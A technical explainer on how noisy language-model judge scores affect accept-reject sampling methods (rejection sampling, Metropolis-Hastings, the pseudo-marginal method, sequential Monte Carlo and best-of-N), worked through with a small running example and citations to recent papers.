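# Noisy judge scores in accept-reject sampling of AI outputs: when the target distribution survives

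## Target distributions, accept-reject rules and noisy judges

Accept-reject sampling is a family of methods for drawing from a probability distribution that is hard to draw from directly. A program draws candidates from an easier distribution and keeps or discards each one by a random rule, chosen so that the kept candidates follow the harder distribution. The best-known version, the Metropolis algorithm, dates from 1953. Researchers now apply these methods to language models. The candidates are texts that a model writes, and the rule depends on a score from a judge, which may be a trained reward model or a language model prompted to grade the texts.

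Judges of the second kind often return different scores for the same text. Suppose a program has accepted an output and stored its score, and the judge then scores a rival. The program can compare the rival's score with the stored one, or it can have the judge rescore the current output first. Rescoring generally changes the distribution that the kept outputs follow, even though it brings in more evidence. Reusing the stored score need not change that distribution, even if the score was too high or too low by chance.

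### The distribution the program is after

Call the language model that writes the candidates the base model, and let p(x) be the probability that it produces output x. The weight w(x) is a non-negative number saying how much more often x should appear than the base model alone would produce it. Together they define the target distribution:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p(x)\,w(x).$$

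Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text, but the methods below don't need it. The target depends only on the ratios between weights, so if every weight doubles, Z doubles too and the target doesn't change.

Many quantities can serve as a weight. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the weight is 1 for a text that obeys a given grammar and 0 for any other. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) has the model grade its own answer and computes the weight from the probabilities the model assigns to a "correct" and an "incorrect" verdict. A common choice is the exponential of a reward, which gives what *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls a tilted distribution.

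One reason to sample from a target distribution, rather than generate a hundred outputs and return the one with the top score, is that judges make mistakes, and the top scorer among many candidates is unusually likely to be one the judge overrated. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, point out that picking the best of n has no fixed target. Raising n keeps pushing the result toward higher scores and away from the base model, and in their experiments quality eventually declined. A sampler with a fixed target gets closer to the same distribution the longer it runs.

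Some questions are about frequencies. A safety researcher may want to know which bad outputs a model is liable to produce, and the single worst text matters little if the model would almost never write it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore uses weights that grow as the reward falls, but keeps p(x) in the target so that the sampler favours bad outputs the model might plausibly write. Majority voting also depends on frequencies. Cheng and colleagues note that if a batch of solutions follows the target, a plain majority vote over the final answers estimates the target's most probable answer with no further correction. Someone who wants one good answer and trusts the judge completely has much less need to sample from a target distribution.

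A small example shows most of what can go wrong. The base model has two outputs, A and B, each with probability 1/2. The judge gives A a weight of 1 or 3 with equal chance, so 2 on average, and always gives B a weight of 1. If the intended weights are these averages, then Z = 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/2, and the target distribution is A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

### Rejection sampling and Metropolis-Hastings

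The simplest accept-reject method is rejection sampling. Given a number c at least as large as every weight, the program draws x from the base model and keeps it with probability w(x)/c. Otherwise it discards x and draws again. With the averages 2 and 1 as exact weights and c = 2, the program keeps every A and half of the Bs, so A turns up twice as often, as the weights require. The drawbacks are that c must be known and that the program needs c/Z draws on average for each output it keeps, which is impractical when a few outputs have enormous weights.

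Metropolis-Hastings does away with c. The program holds a current output x and draws a proposal x' from some distribution q(x' | x), which may depend on x. It moves to x' with probability

$$\alpha(x, x') = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays at x, which then counts once more in the sample. Z appears in both π(x') and π(x), so it cancels. The sequence of current outputs is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one.

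The formula looks arbitrary until one multiplies it out. For two different outputs, the probability of being at x under the target and then moving to x' is π(x) q(x' | x) α(x, x'), which equals the smaller of π(x) q(x' | x) and π(x') q(x | x'). Swap x and x' and nothing changes. So under the target, the traffic from x to x' exactly matches the traffic from x' to x. This property is detailed balance, and Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, prove in two short steps that the Metropolis-Hastings rule has it and that it makes the target a stationary distribution, one that a step of the chain leaves unchanged. The intuition is easy enough: if every pair of outputs trades equal traffic, no output gains or loses probability. (Other acceptance rules achieve the same balance, among them Barker's rule, which matters when the judge votes between two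 outputs instead of scoring them.)

Now let each proposal be a fresh draw from the base model, so that q(x' | x) is just p(x'). The ratio becomes

$$\frac{p(x')\,w(x')\,p(x)}{p(x)\,w(x)\,p(x')} = \frac{w(x')}{w(x)}.$$

The base probabilities no longer appear, so the program must be able to draw from the base model but doesn't need the probability of any text. The method therefore works even through an interface that returns only text. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) applies this rule to complete responses.

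In the running example, suppose for now that the weights of A and B are exactly 2 and 1. From A, the program proposes B half the time and accepts it half the time, so it moves with probability 1/4. From B, it proposes A half the time and always accepts, so it moves with probability 1/2. Under the target distribution, the program is at A with probability 2/3 and at B with probability 1/3, so the probability of a move from A to B is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and the probability of a move from B to A is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

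How much cancels depends on the proposal. Faria and Smith keep the current output up to a random position and let the model rewrite the rest. The base probabilities still cancel, but a ratio of the two outputs' lengths remains, because the program picks the position uniformly and the rewrite can change the text's length. If the program prompts a model to revise the current text, there is no reason to expect a clean cancellation. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), which evolves training tasks this way, states that reversible edits do not guarantee symmetric proposal probabilities, and that an exact version would need both a correction factor and exact rewards.

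### A stationary target is not yet a sample from it

Detailed balance guarantees that a chain which already follows the target will keep following it, but not that a chain started elsewhere will converge to it. Roberts and Rosenthal give a three-state example in which the chain can move between states 1 and 2, but never between either of them and state 3. The uniform distribution is stationary, but a chain that starts in state 1 never reaches state 3.

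Ruling this out takes two more conditions. The chain must be able to reach every region with positive target probability, and it must not cycle through regions in a fixed order. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) rightly describes such requirements as quite minimal. Fresh draws from the base model satisfy them as long as the base model can produce every output the target includes, and the chain then eventually converges.

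Mixing, the chain's approach to its stationary distribution, can be slow. With fresh proposals, its speed depends on R, the largest value of π(x)/p(x), which is the most the target inflates any output's probability. Wang (2020) proves a sharp rate in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*. From the worst starting point, the distance to the target shrinks like (1 − 1/R)ⁿ after n steps, up to constants when the outputs are discrete. With A and B and exact weights, R is 4/3 and the error falls by a factor of four at every step. If the target makes some output a thousand times more probable than the base model does, the bound shrinks by only 0.1 percent per step and takes about 4,600 steps to fall to one percent.

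Long texts make this worse. Kurennoy and colleagues study a sampler that combines two language models token by token, which makes the probabilities of whole responses slightly wrong. In their toy case with four possible responses, one branch gets a probability of 5/8 instead of 1/2. One accept-reject step brings that down to 17/32. But if N independent copies of the toy case are joined into one long response, the number of draws needed to bring the error noticeably below its maximum grows exponentially with N. For 1,000 copies, a text of 2,000 tokens, the leading term of their formula gives roughly 10¹⁴ draws. A better way of choosing among the draws would not help, because it could not select a response that the model never generated.

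Rewriting only part of the text avoids redrawing all of it but has a different problem. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that a solution's approach often depends on a choice near its beginning, and a uniformly random cut rarely falls early enough to revise that choice. If the choice is at token 20 of a 1,000-token solution, only about 2 percent of steps can change it. In the other steps, the chain revises later parts of an approach it may need to abandon.

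Some evidence suggests that practical samplers stop before reaching their target distribution. Karan and Du's chain targets a power of the base model's own probabilities, so its weights are computed from the model, without a noisy judge. Its outputs show better reasoning than ordinary ones. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) compares 400 steps of such a chain with a greedy hill climber and attributes the gains to a search for high-probability text. The results barely depended on the exponent that defines the target, which is hard to explain if the chain had reached it. So even if a proof shows that noisy scores leave the target stationary, a sampler may not run long enough to reach it.

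### What a noisy judge changes

Everything above treats w(x) as a number that the program can look up. A language model judge instead returns a random number W on each call, and W can differ from the weight the user intended because of random noise, systematic error, or both. Random noise is the variation between calls on the same text. Systematic error is the difference between the judge's long-run average and the intended weight. Averaging over more calls reduces the noise but not the systematic error.

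Both kinds of error are large enough to matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put the same questions to two judges many times and found that repetition alone accounted for 44.7 percent of the variance in scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, differences between judges were larger than the variation within one. A single judge's scores varied over ten runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05, while three different judges disagreed by two to four times as much. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), answers by the model Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 8.02 out of 10 with Qwen itself as the judge and 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This gap is systematic, so asking Qwen to score the answers again would not close it.

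Systematic error in the judge changes the sampler's target distribution. If the judge on average doubles the weight of long answers, even a perfect sampler will produce too many of them. (Doubling the weight of every answer is harmless because the factor is absorbed into Z.) No accept-reject rule can correct this error, and Zhu and Lu (2026) observe in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that the true reward is never available in practice. It therefore makes sense to define the target by the judge's average and ask how the noise affects it. W is an unbiased weight estimate if its average over judge calls is w(x), or the same constant multiple of w(x) for every x. The judge in the running example meets this condition by construction. Most real judges, however, return a rating, say from 1 to 10, and converting a noisy rating into a weight introduces another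 bias.

With an unbiased judge, whether the target distribution survives depends on how the program handles the current output's score. *A survey of Monte Carlo methods for noisy and costly densities* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2021) presents the two classical schemes as a single algorithm that differs in one line. The pseudo-marginal method uses a retained score, which is the number the program drew when it proposed the current output. Monte Carlo within Metropolis uses a redrawn score, which the program draws anew for the current output at every comparison. Language models add a third possibility, the frozen score, which the program fixes once per text and returns on every later visit. Both a cache and a fully deterministic judge produce frozen scores.

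Suppose the chain sits at A, the judge having returned a 3 when the program proposed it, and B arrives with its usual 1.

- With a retained score, the program accepts B with probability 1/3, and the probability stays at 1/3 for every B that arrives until the program accepts something else. When A next comes up as a proposal, even while the chain is still at A, the judge scores it afresh.
- With a redrawn score, the old 3 is irrelevant. The judge scores A again, and the program accepts B with probability 1/3 or with certainty, depending on whether the new number is 3 or 1. The next B brings another toss of the coin.
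- With a frozen score, the acceptance probability is 1/3 now and on every later visit to A.

Only the retained score preserves the target of 2/3 and 1/3 here. *Pseudo-marginal MCMC* (Nishihara, 2013) explains that the output and its score together form the state of an ordinary, exact Metropolis-Hastings chain. Redrawing the score breaks that construction and in general shifts the stationary distribution. Freezing also gives an exact chain, but for the wrong weights, because A's first score, either 1 or 3, serves as its weight for the whole run instead of the correct value, 2.

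## Selecting outputs in one pass: rejection sampling, weighted resampling and best-of-N

A chain compares its current output with many other candidates, so it matters whether the program retains, redraws or freezes that output's score. One-pass methods judge each candidate only once, which mostly avoids this problem and makes noise easier to handle, but it's still easy to change the target distribution by accident.

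### Rejection sampling with a random score

Rejection sampling keeps a draw x with probability w(x)/c. Suppose the program has only the judge's random number W, and keeps x with probability W/c instead. The probability that it draws x and then keeps it is

$$p(x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{W}{c}\,\Big|\,x\right] = \frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{c},$$

where E stands for the average over judge calls. Perfect weights would give exactly the same probability, so the kept outputs follow the target however noisy the judge is. The noise averages out because each score affects a single decision, and the chance of keeping the candidate is simply proportional to the score. (Metropolis-Hastings divides one score by another and caps the result at one, and averages don't pass through those operations unchanged.)

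The argument holds only if W lies between 0 and c on every call, not just on average. In the running example, the judge gives A a 1 or a 3 and always gives B a 1. With c = 3, the program keeps A with probability 1/3 or 1, so 2/3 on average, and keeps B with probability 1/3. The odds are 2:1, as intended. Setting c = 2 would be enough if the program knew the true weights of 2 and 1, but with noisy scores, a 3 gives an acceptance probability of 1.5, which the program has to clip to 1. It then keeps A with probability 1/2 or 1, so 3/4 on average, and B with probability 1/2, and the odds fall to 1.5:1. Averaging two scores of each text before clipping raises the odds to 1.75:1, because an average is less likely than a single score to exceed 2.

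Some samplers clip on purpose, because a safe c may be unknown or may not exist. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) show that with exact weights, the kept outputs have probabilities proportional to p(x) min(w(x), c). They also show that the total variation distance between this distribution and the target is at most the target's probability of drawing an output whose weight exceeds c. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In one test, they sampled a Poisson distribution with mean 11 using draws from one with mean 10. The weights have no upper limit, so ordinary rejection sampling is impossible, but the clipped version came within 0.0001 of the target while keeping a quarter of its draws.

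With a noisy judge, however, the cap acts on W, so the effective weight is the average of min(W, c). In the example, neither true weight exceeds 2, so the bound for exact weights gives an error of zero at c = 2. The noisy sampler still returns A with probability 3/5 instead of 2/3. To be safe, c must be at least the judge's highest possible score. Clipping at the bottom can also distort the weights. Llorente and colleagues give an example in which replacing negative noisy values with zero raises the average above the true value. This would mostly favour outputs with weights near zero, which the sampler should almost never keep.

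Each draw's score also needs fresh noise, because a frozen score causes the same problem here as in a chain. This hardly matters for long texts, because the base model almost never writes the same text twice.

A program can also limit the number of tries. *Energy-Inspired Models* describes truncated rejection sampling, in which the program returns the last candidate if it has accepted none within the limit. Its outputs then follow a mixture of the target distribution and the base model's distribution. With c = 3, the program in the example accepts half its draws. If it is limited to two tries, it returns an unfiltered second draw half the time, and A's probability drops to 7/12.

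### Votes, majorities and retries

When the judge answers only yes or no, the program can keep a candidate if the answer is yes. This is the same method with W equal to 1 or 0 and c = 1. The kept outputs are distributed in proportion to p(x) P(yes | x), so the weight is the probability of a yes. The randomness of the answer causes no error relative to that target.

People often call a judge several times per output to make it more reliable, and this changes the weight each output gets. Suppose the judge returns yes for output A with probability 0.8 and for output B with probability 0.4, independently on each call, and the base model produces both equally often.

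| Rule for keeping a candidate | Chance of keeping A | Chance of keeping B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, yes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| At least two yeses in three votes | 0.896 | 0.352 | 2.55 |
| Three yeses in three votes | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 |
| Ask up to three times, stop at the first yes | 0.992 | 0.784 | 1.27 |

Each of these rules samples its own target exactly. Requiring k unanimous yes votes raises the weight to the power k. With enough votes, a majority rule keeps every A and no Bs, because A's yes-probability is above one half and B's is below it. Rerunning the judge on an output until it returns a yes weakens the filter, and unlimited retries remove it. This rule can be adopted by accident, because a pipeline that automatically reruns failed checks implements it.

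A program could instead use the fraction of yes votes as the acceptance probability, which keeps the odds at 2. But each text then has the same chance of being kept as with one vote, so the extra calls have no benefit. One vote is enough if the user wants to weight texts by their yes-probability, while a majority vote comes closer to keeping only texts that the judge would usually approve.

Majority votes don't always favour correct answers, either. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) draws each noisy verdict from a randomly chosen member of a panel of eight LLM judges, then takes the majority of k such calls. More calls lower the share of correct answers among those accepted exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate by a larger factor for wrong answers than for correct ones. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers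 from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. The proportional increase was larger for wrong answers, though the effect on final success was negligible. At least six of the eight judges had accepted a third of the wrong answers, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to pass. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate with 64 candidates.

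### What resampling cannot fix

The distribution of the kept outputs also determines how much repeated sampling can achieve. Let u be the chance that the model's answer is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among accepted answers, the correct share is

$$\frac{u\,t}{u\,t + (1-u)\,f}.$$

The share of accepted answers that are correct doesn't depend on the number of tries. If the model is right 20 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 80 percent of correct answers (t = 0.8) and 40 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.4), a third of accepted answers are correct. Iyengar's formula multiplies this share by the chance that the verifier accepts anything, which gives a success rate of 16 percent with one try and 32 percent with five. More tries add almost nothing, because the success rate can't exceed one third. Taking a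 majority of three verifier votes on each answer would raise that ceiling to 39 percent, while asking the verifier up to three times and accepting the answer on any yes would lower it to 24 percent.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for programming tasks. They used the unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier and much more extensive hidden tests as the truth. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Among solutions that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some weak models' accepted solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so those models could not match it even with unlimited tries.

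They then gave a correct solution a reward of 1, a wrong solution that passed a penalty, and no passing solution a score of 0. When the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in the comparison, even with no penalty for computation. Although the distribution of accepted solutions to any one task is the same on every attempt, models solve the easy tasks quickly, so the tasks still open after many attempts are hard ones, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong.

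Iyengar replicated part of this work and found a correlation that seems to contradict it. Across 17 models, wrong HumanEval solutions from stronger models passed the ordinary tests more often, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. This rate is f, the chance that a wrong answer passes, but the ceiling depends on the chance that a passing answer is wrong. Stronger models make mistakes that pass more often, but they make few enough of them that their accepted answers are still more reliable.

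None of these failures comes from random noise, since a unit test usually returns the same result every time. A filter can also lower the success rate when very few attempts are allowed. Iyengar reports that for a software agent with one attempt per issue, an LLM verifier with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent because it rejected correct patches.

### Weighted resampling

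Weighted resampling, also called sampling-importance-resampling, does without the constant c. The program draws a pool of N candidates from the base model, scores each one, and returns candidate i with probability

$$\frac{W_i}{W_1 + \cdots + W_N}.$$

In a large pool, the noise averages out in both the numerator and the denominator, so an unbiased weight estimate is enough. Llorente and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, weighted estimates of this kind converge to what the average weights would give, though their variance is higher than with exact weights.

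In a finite pool the method is biased even if the weights are exact. In the running example with N = 2, a quarter of pools contain only A, a quarter contain only B, and half contain both. With exact weights the program picks A from a mixed pool two thirds of the time, so A's total probability is 7/12, or 0.583, instead of 0.667. With the noisy judge, it picks A from a mixed pool with probability 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the score, and the total falls to 0.5625. The total falls further because A's score is also part of the sum that the program divides by, so a score that is too high raises A's chance by less than a score that is too low reduces it. For larger pools the shortfall is roughly 0.15/N with exact weights and 0.22/N with noisy ones, so A's probability still converges to 0.667 as the pool grows, but more slowly with noise.

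Metropolis-Hastings can use the same pool by starting at the first candidate and treating the others as successive proposals. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that this gets at least as close to the target as weighted resampling does, for every pool size and a family of distance measures that includes total variation and KL divergence. In their first experiment, they combined three small artificial models with a four-token vocabulary, which let them compute every probability. With nine candidates, Metropolis-Hastings had a lower average divergence than weighted resampling in all five settings, and in three of them it also beat weighted resampling with 51 candidates.

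A repeat of the comparison used two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma model, one specialised for accuracy and one for brevity, on short continuations of answers to 50 school mathematics questions. In the condition halfway through an answer with equal weight on both models, with two candidates, Metropolis-Hastings removed 96.8 percent of the average divergence and weighted resampling removed 76.0 percent. On complete answers to 1,319 questions, both methods improved on the uncorrected sampler, but their accuracies differed by at most 0.14 percentage points. A simple majority vote over 17 answers beat Metropolis-Hastings by 1.2 to 1.6 points.

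The program in these experiments computes the weights exactly from the models' token probabilities, so they are not noisy. The theorem extends to noisy weights if we treat an output and its score as a single response and the chain retains scores. But it then compares the distributions of these pairs and doesn't guarantee the same ordering for the outputs alone. The ordering does hold for the outputs in the running example, where Metropolis-Hastings with two candidates and retained scores returns A with probability 0.583, against 0.5625.

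### Resampling during generation

Weighted resampling finishes every text before it scores any, which wastes computation on drafts that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo resamples during generation. It keeps N partial texts, called particles, and extends each by a token or a block of tokens. It then weights each particle by its new score divided by its score before the extension, and draws N particles in proportion to those weights, which tends to duplicate promising drafts and drop poor ones. It repeats these steps until the texts are finished.

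The scores of partial texts usually come from a process reward model, which estimates how well a partial text will turn out. In the product of the weights along a text's history, each intermediate score appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels, and in a large enough pool only the final score determines the target. Noisy intermediate scores also cancel, as long as the program stores each score and reuses it as the next denominator. If it has the judge score the same partial text again instead, the two scores differ and don't cancel.

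In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate the reward to expect from a partial text without training a reward model. They complete the text several times and average the rewards, correcting for how the completions were drawn. The resulting estimate is random but unbiased. With Qwen2.5-7B, their sampler scored 87.8 percent on HumanEval and 78.4 percent on MATH-500. We can learn little from these results about the effect of noise, because the sampler uses the random estimates only when it revises duplicates with low rewards. The main generation stage uses scores that take less compute and don't account for how the text might continue.

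The best available theory is in Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*. They assume exact final rewards and a process reward model with fixed errors, so their results concern systematic error in the intermediate scores. For texts of H steps and N particles, they prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

$$H\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{act}}\,(1 + C_{\chi^2})}{N}}.$$

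C_act is the largest factor by which the target can raise the probability of any single step above the base model's. The other constant is an upper limit on the process reward model's error, measured by the chi-square divergence between the correct and estimated distributions of partial texts. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of particles needed for the same bound. With perfect scores, 64 steps and C_act = 2, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 820,000 particles, so the guarantee is weak at practical sizes.

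Even with perfect scores, though, the standard algorithm needs more particles for longer texts. The number grows at least like the square root of H, because the particles compete at every step. Golowich and colleagues fix this by giving each extended particle its own rejection test, so that a single particle is enough when the scores are perfect. If the scores are wrong by even a constant factor, any method that chooses its current particles without using later scores needs more of them as texts get longer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* similarly observes that small verifier errors can build up during generation until standard decoding methods fail badly.

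To test the theory, Golowich and colleagues had a small Qwen model answer one prompt and used the sampler to imitate its answers to another, a target they could also sample directly. With 32 particles, sampling errors were larger when process scores were worse, as the theory predicts. Sequential Monte Carlo also beat best-of-N on most MATH-500 problems, but on ten problems they examined closely, process scores further from the correct ones often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions but also some correct ones.

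### Best-of-N under noise

Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring output, has no fixed target distribution. In the running example, a program that breaks ties at random returns A with probability 0.63 for N = 2, 0.72 for N = 3 and 0.96 for N = 10. A larger pool is more likely to contain an A that happened to score 3.

Noise does two kinds of damage here. It makes the program pick worse candidates, and it makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, the judge adds independent noise with standard deviation e, and both are normally distributed. Let κ be the average maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. A standard result, which Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt to language models, gives

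$$\text{measured gain} = \kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{true gain} = \kappa\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With s = e = 1 and 16 candidates, the winner appears 2.5 points better than average but is only 1.25 points better. With a noiseless judge, the winner would be 1.77 points better than average.

Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. The final score on those items overstated accuracy on fresh ones by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These numbers don't carry over directly to a single best-of-N choice, because the loops reuse the same items over many rounds. The remedy does carry over, which is to score the winner again with data that played no part in selecting it. In the loops, rescoring with 64 fresh items removed the average bias in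 the reported gains, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much is lost when an LLM judge selects the output, using 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but choosing the top scorer captured only 21 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and 67 percent of pairs were tied. When the judge compared two responses directly, it recovered 61 percent of the possible gain, compared with 21 percent when it scored them separately.

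Whether to pick the top scorer or accept anything above a threshold depends on the verifier. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-N for the same compute, and that both reach the same accuracy in the limit. Their accuracy depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers it accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts as the threshold moves. The paper also shows that results with few samples generally don't predict results with many. For best-of-N, this is because accuracy in a huge pool depends only on the candidates with the very highest scores, and a small pool contains few of those. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score from a collection of verifiers gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on MATH-500, well above the roughly 81 percent from accepting on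 judges' votes. On GPQA, the same procedure gave about 43 percent, less than a single judge call did.

### When the top noisy score is an exact sample

There is one kind of noise for which picking the top score amounts to weighted resampling. Let candidate i have true reward rᵢ, and let the judge return rᵢ + Gᵢ/β, where the Gᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that G is at most t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ). Multiplying every score by β doesn't change the ranking. Candidate i wins if its total βrᵢ + Gᵢ takes some value t and every other total falls below t. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others, and adding up over t, gives

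$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\beta r_i - t}\, \exp\!\Big(-\sum_j e^{\beta r_j - t}\Big)\,dt = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}.$$

Substituting v = e⁻ᵗ makes the integral elementary. The result is the softmax of the rewards βrᵢ over the pool, which is exactly the probability that weighted resampling would use with weights exp(βrᵢ). So with Gumbel noise, the distribution of the best-of-N winner approaches a fixed limit proportional to p(x) exp(βr(x)) as the pool grows. The noise level sets β, since the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.28/β. If that standard deviation is one point on the judge's scale, a candidate is about 3.6 times as likely to win as another in the pool whose true reward is one point lower.

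The identity depends on the shape of the noise's upper tail, because the winner of a large pool nearly always has an extreme score. A Gumbel tail falls off exponentially, so one extra point of true reward multiplies the chance of reaching any very high score by the same factor. A normal tail falls off faster, so a better candidate's advantage grows without limit as the pool grows, and best-of-N drifts toward the output with the highest true reward. If the tail is heavy, like a power law, the advantage vanishes and the winner of a huge pool looks like an ordinary draw from the base model. A judge that returns whole numbers from 1 to 10 has no such tail and produces many ties.

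A program with a deterministic reward can add Gumbel noise itself, which guarantees that the identity holds. If the judge is also noisy, the program is in effect resampling with exponentials of noisy ratings as weights, and the average of those exponentials may not be proportional to the weight the user intended.

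## Keeping the current output's score: the pseudo-marginal method

The pseudo-marginal method keeps the current output's score until the chain moves to another output. If the judge's weight estimates are unbiased, the method samples the target exactly in the long run, however noisy the judge is. The noise only slows the chain, though sometimes so much that the guarantee is of little practical use.

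### The algorithm

The program first draws an output x from the base model, has the judge score it, and stores the score W. If W is zero, it draws another output, because later steps divide by W. Each step then runs as follows.

1. Draw a proposal x' from the base model.
2. Have the judge score x' with fresh randomness, even if the same text has come up before. Call the score W'.
3. With probability min(1, W'/W), move to x' and store W' in place of W.
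4. Otherwise stay at x and keep W.
5. Either way, add the current output to the sample.

Step 4 can look like a bug because it keeps both the output and its old score after a rejection. Even if the chain has rejected forty proposals in a row and W looks suspiciously high, the program must not simply replace W with a new score. The program needs to store only the number, as *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Doucet, Pitt and colleagues, 2012) points out. It can discard any text the judge wrote to reach that score.

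The repeats from step 5 also have to stay in the sample, because a good output gets its extra weight from them. If someone deleted consecutive duplicates in the running example, A and B would alternate, and each would make up half the sample.

Proposals from some other distribution q need the usual correction, and the acceptance probability becomes

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')\,W'\,q(x \mid x')}{p(x)\,W\,q(x' \mid x)}\right\}.$$

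For Faria and Smith's partial rewrites, this comes to W'/W times the length of the current output divided by the length of the proposal.

### Why the kept outputs follow the target

The proof treats the output and its stored score as one state, the pair (x, W). Let Q(W | x) be the probability that the judge returns W when it scores x. Steps 1 and 2 then propose the pair (x', W') with probability p(x') Q(W' | x'). Now define a target distribution for pairs:

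$$\tilde{\pi}(x, W) = \frac{p(x)\,Q(W \mid x)\,W}{Z}.$$

The Metropolis-Hastings ratio for a move from (x, W) to (x', W') is

$$\frac{p(x')\,Q(W' \mid x')\,W' \;\cdot\; p(x)\,Q(W \mid x)}{p(x)\,Q(W \mid x)\,W \;\cdot\; p(x')\,Q(W' \mid x')} = \frac{W'}{W}.$$

That is the ratio the program uses in step 3, so the program runs ordinary Metropolis-Hastings on pairs, with no approximation, and detailed balance holds for them. The judge's probabilities Q cancel in the same way as the base model's, so nobody needs to know them.

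The distribution of the outputs alone comes from adding up the probabilities of all pairs that contain x:

$$\sum_{W} \tilde{\pi}(x, W) = \frac{p(x)}{Z} \sum_{W} Q(W \mid x)\,W = \frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{Z} = \pi(x).$$

The judge's scores can't be negative, because some pairs would then have negative probabilities. The judge's average score for x must equal w(x), up to a constant factor shared by all outputs, because the last sum is that average.

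The requirement on the average is easy to break. In *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) used the method to select documents that would teach a set of topics to a statistical learner. They write each estimate as the true value times a random factor, and require the factor's average to be constant. But their weight is a fraction whose denominator they also estimate by simulation. The reciprocal of a noisy estimate is too high on average, by an amount that grows with the noise and so can differ between documents. In their case the error is probably small. They report that about a thousand simulations reduce the relative error for a sixty-word document to 0.05, which makes the reciprocal about 0.25% too high on average. A program that divided by a single noisy judge score could be off by far more.

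Finally, W' must be a fresh draw that depends only on x'. Otherwise Q(W' | x') isn't the probability that the program proposed that score, and the cancellation fails. A cache breaks this requirement because it reuses an old score, and a prompt that shows the judge the current output next to the proposal breaks it because the score then depends on both texts. Asking for a second score whenever the first looks too low, and keeping the higher one, also raises the average.

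The argument so far shows only that the target is stationary. *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (Andrieu and Roberts, 2009) proves that the noisy chain also converges to the target if the chain with exact weights satisfies the usual conditions for convergence and the noisy chain always has some chance of staying where it is. This holds for any amount of noise, but the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

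### The running example, and why stored scores run high

The running example has three pairs of output and score.

| Pair | Chance of being the proposal | Long-run share of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| (A, 1) | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| (A, 3) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (B, 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Each pair's long-run share is its chance of being proposed times its score, divided by Z = 3/2. The shares of the two pairs with A add up to exactly 2/3.

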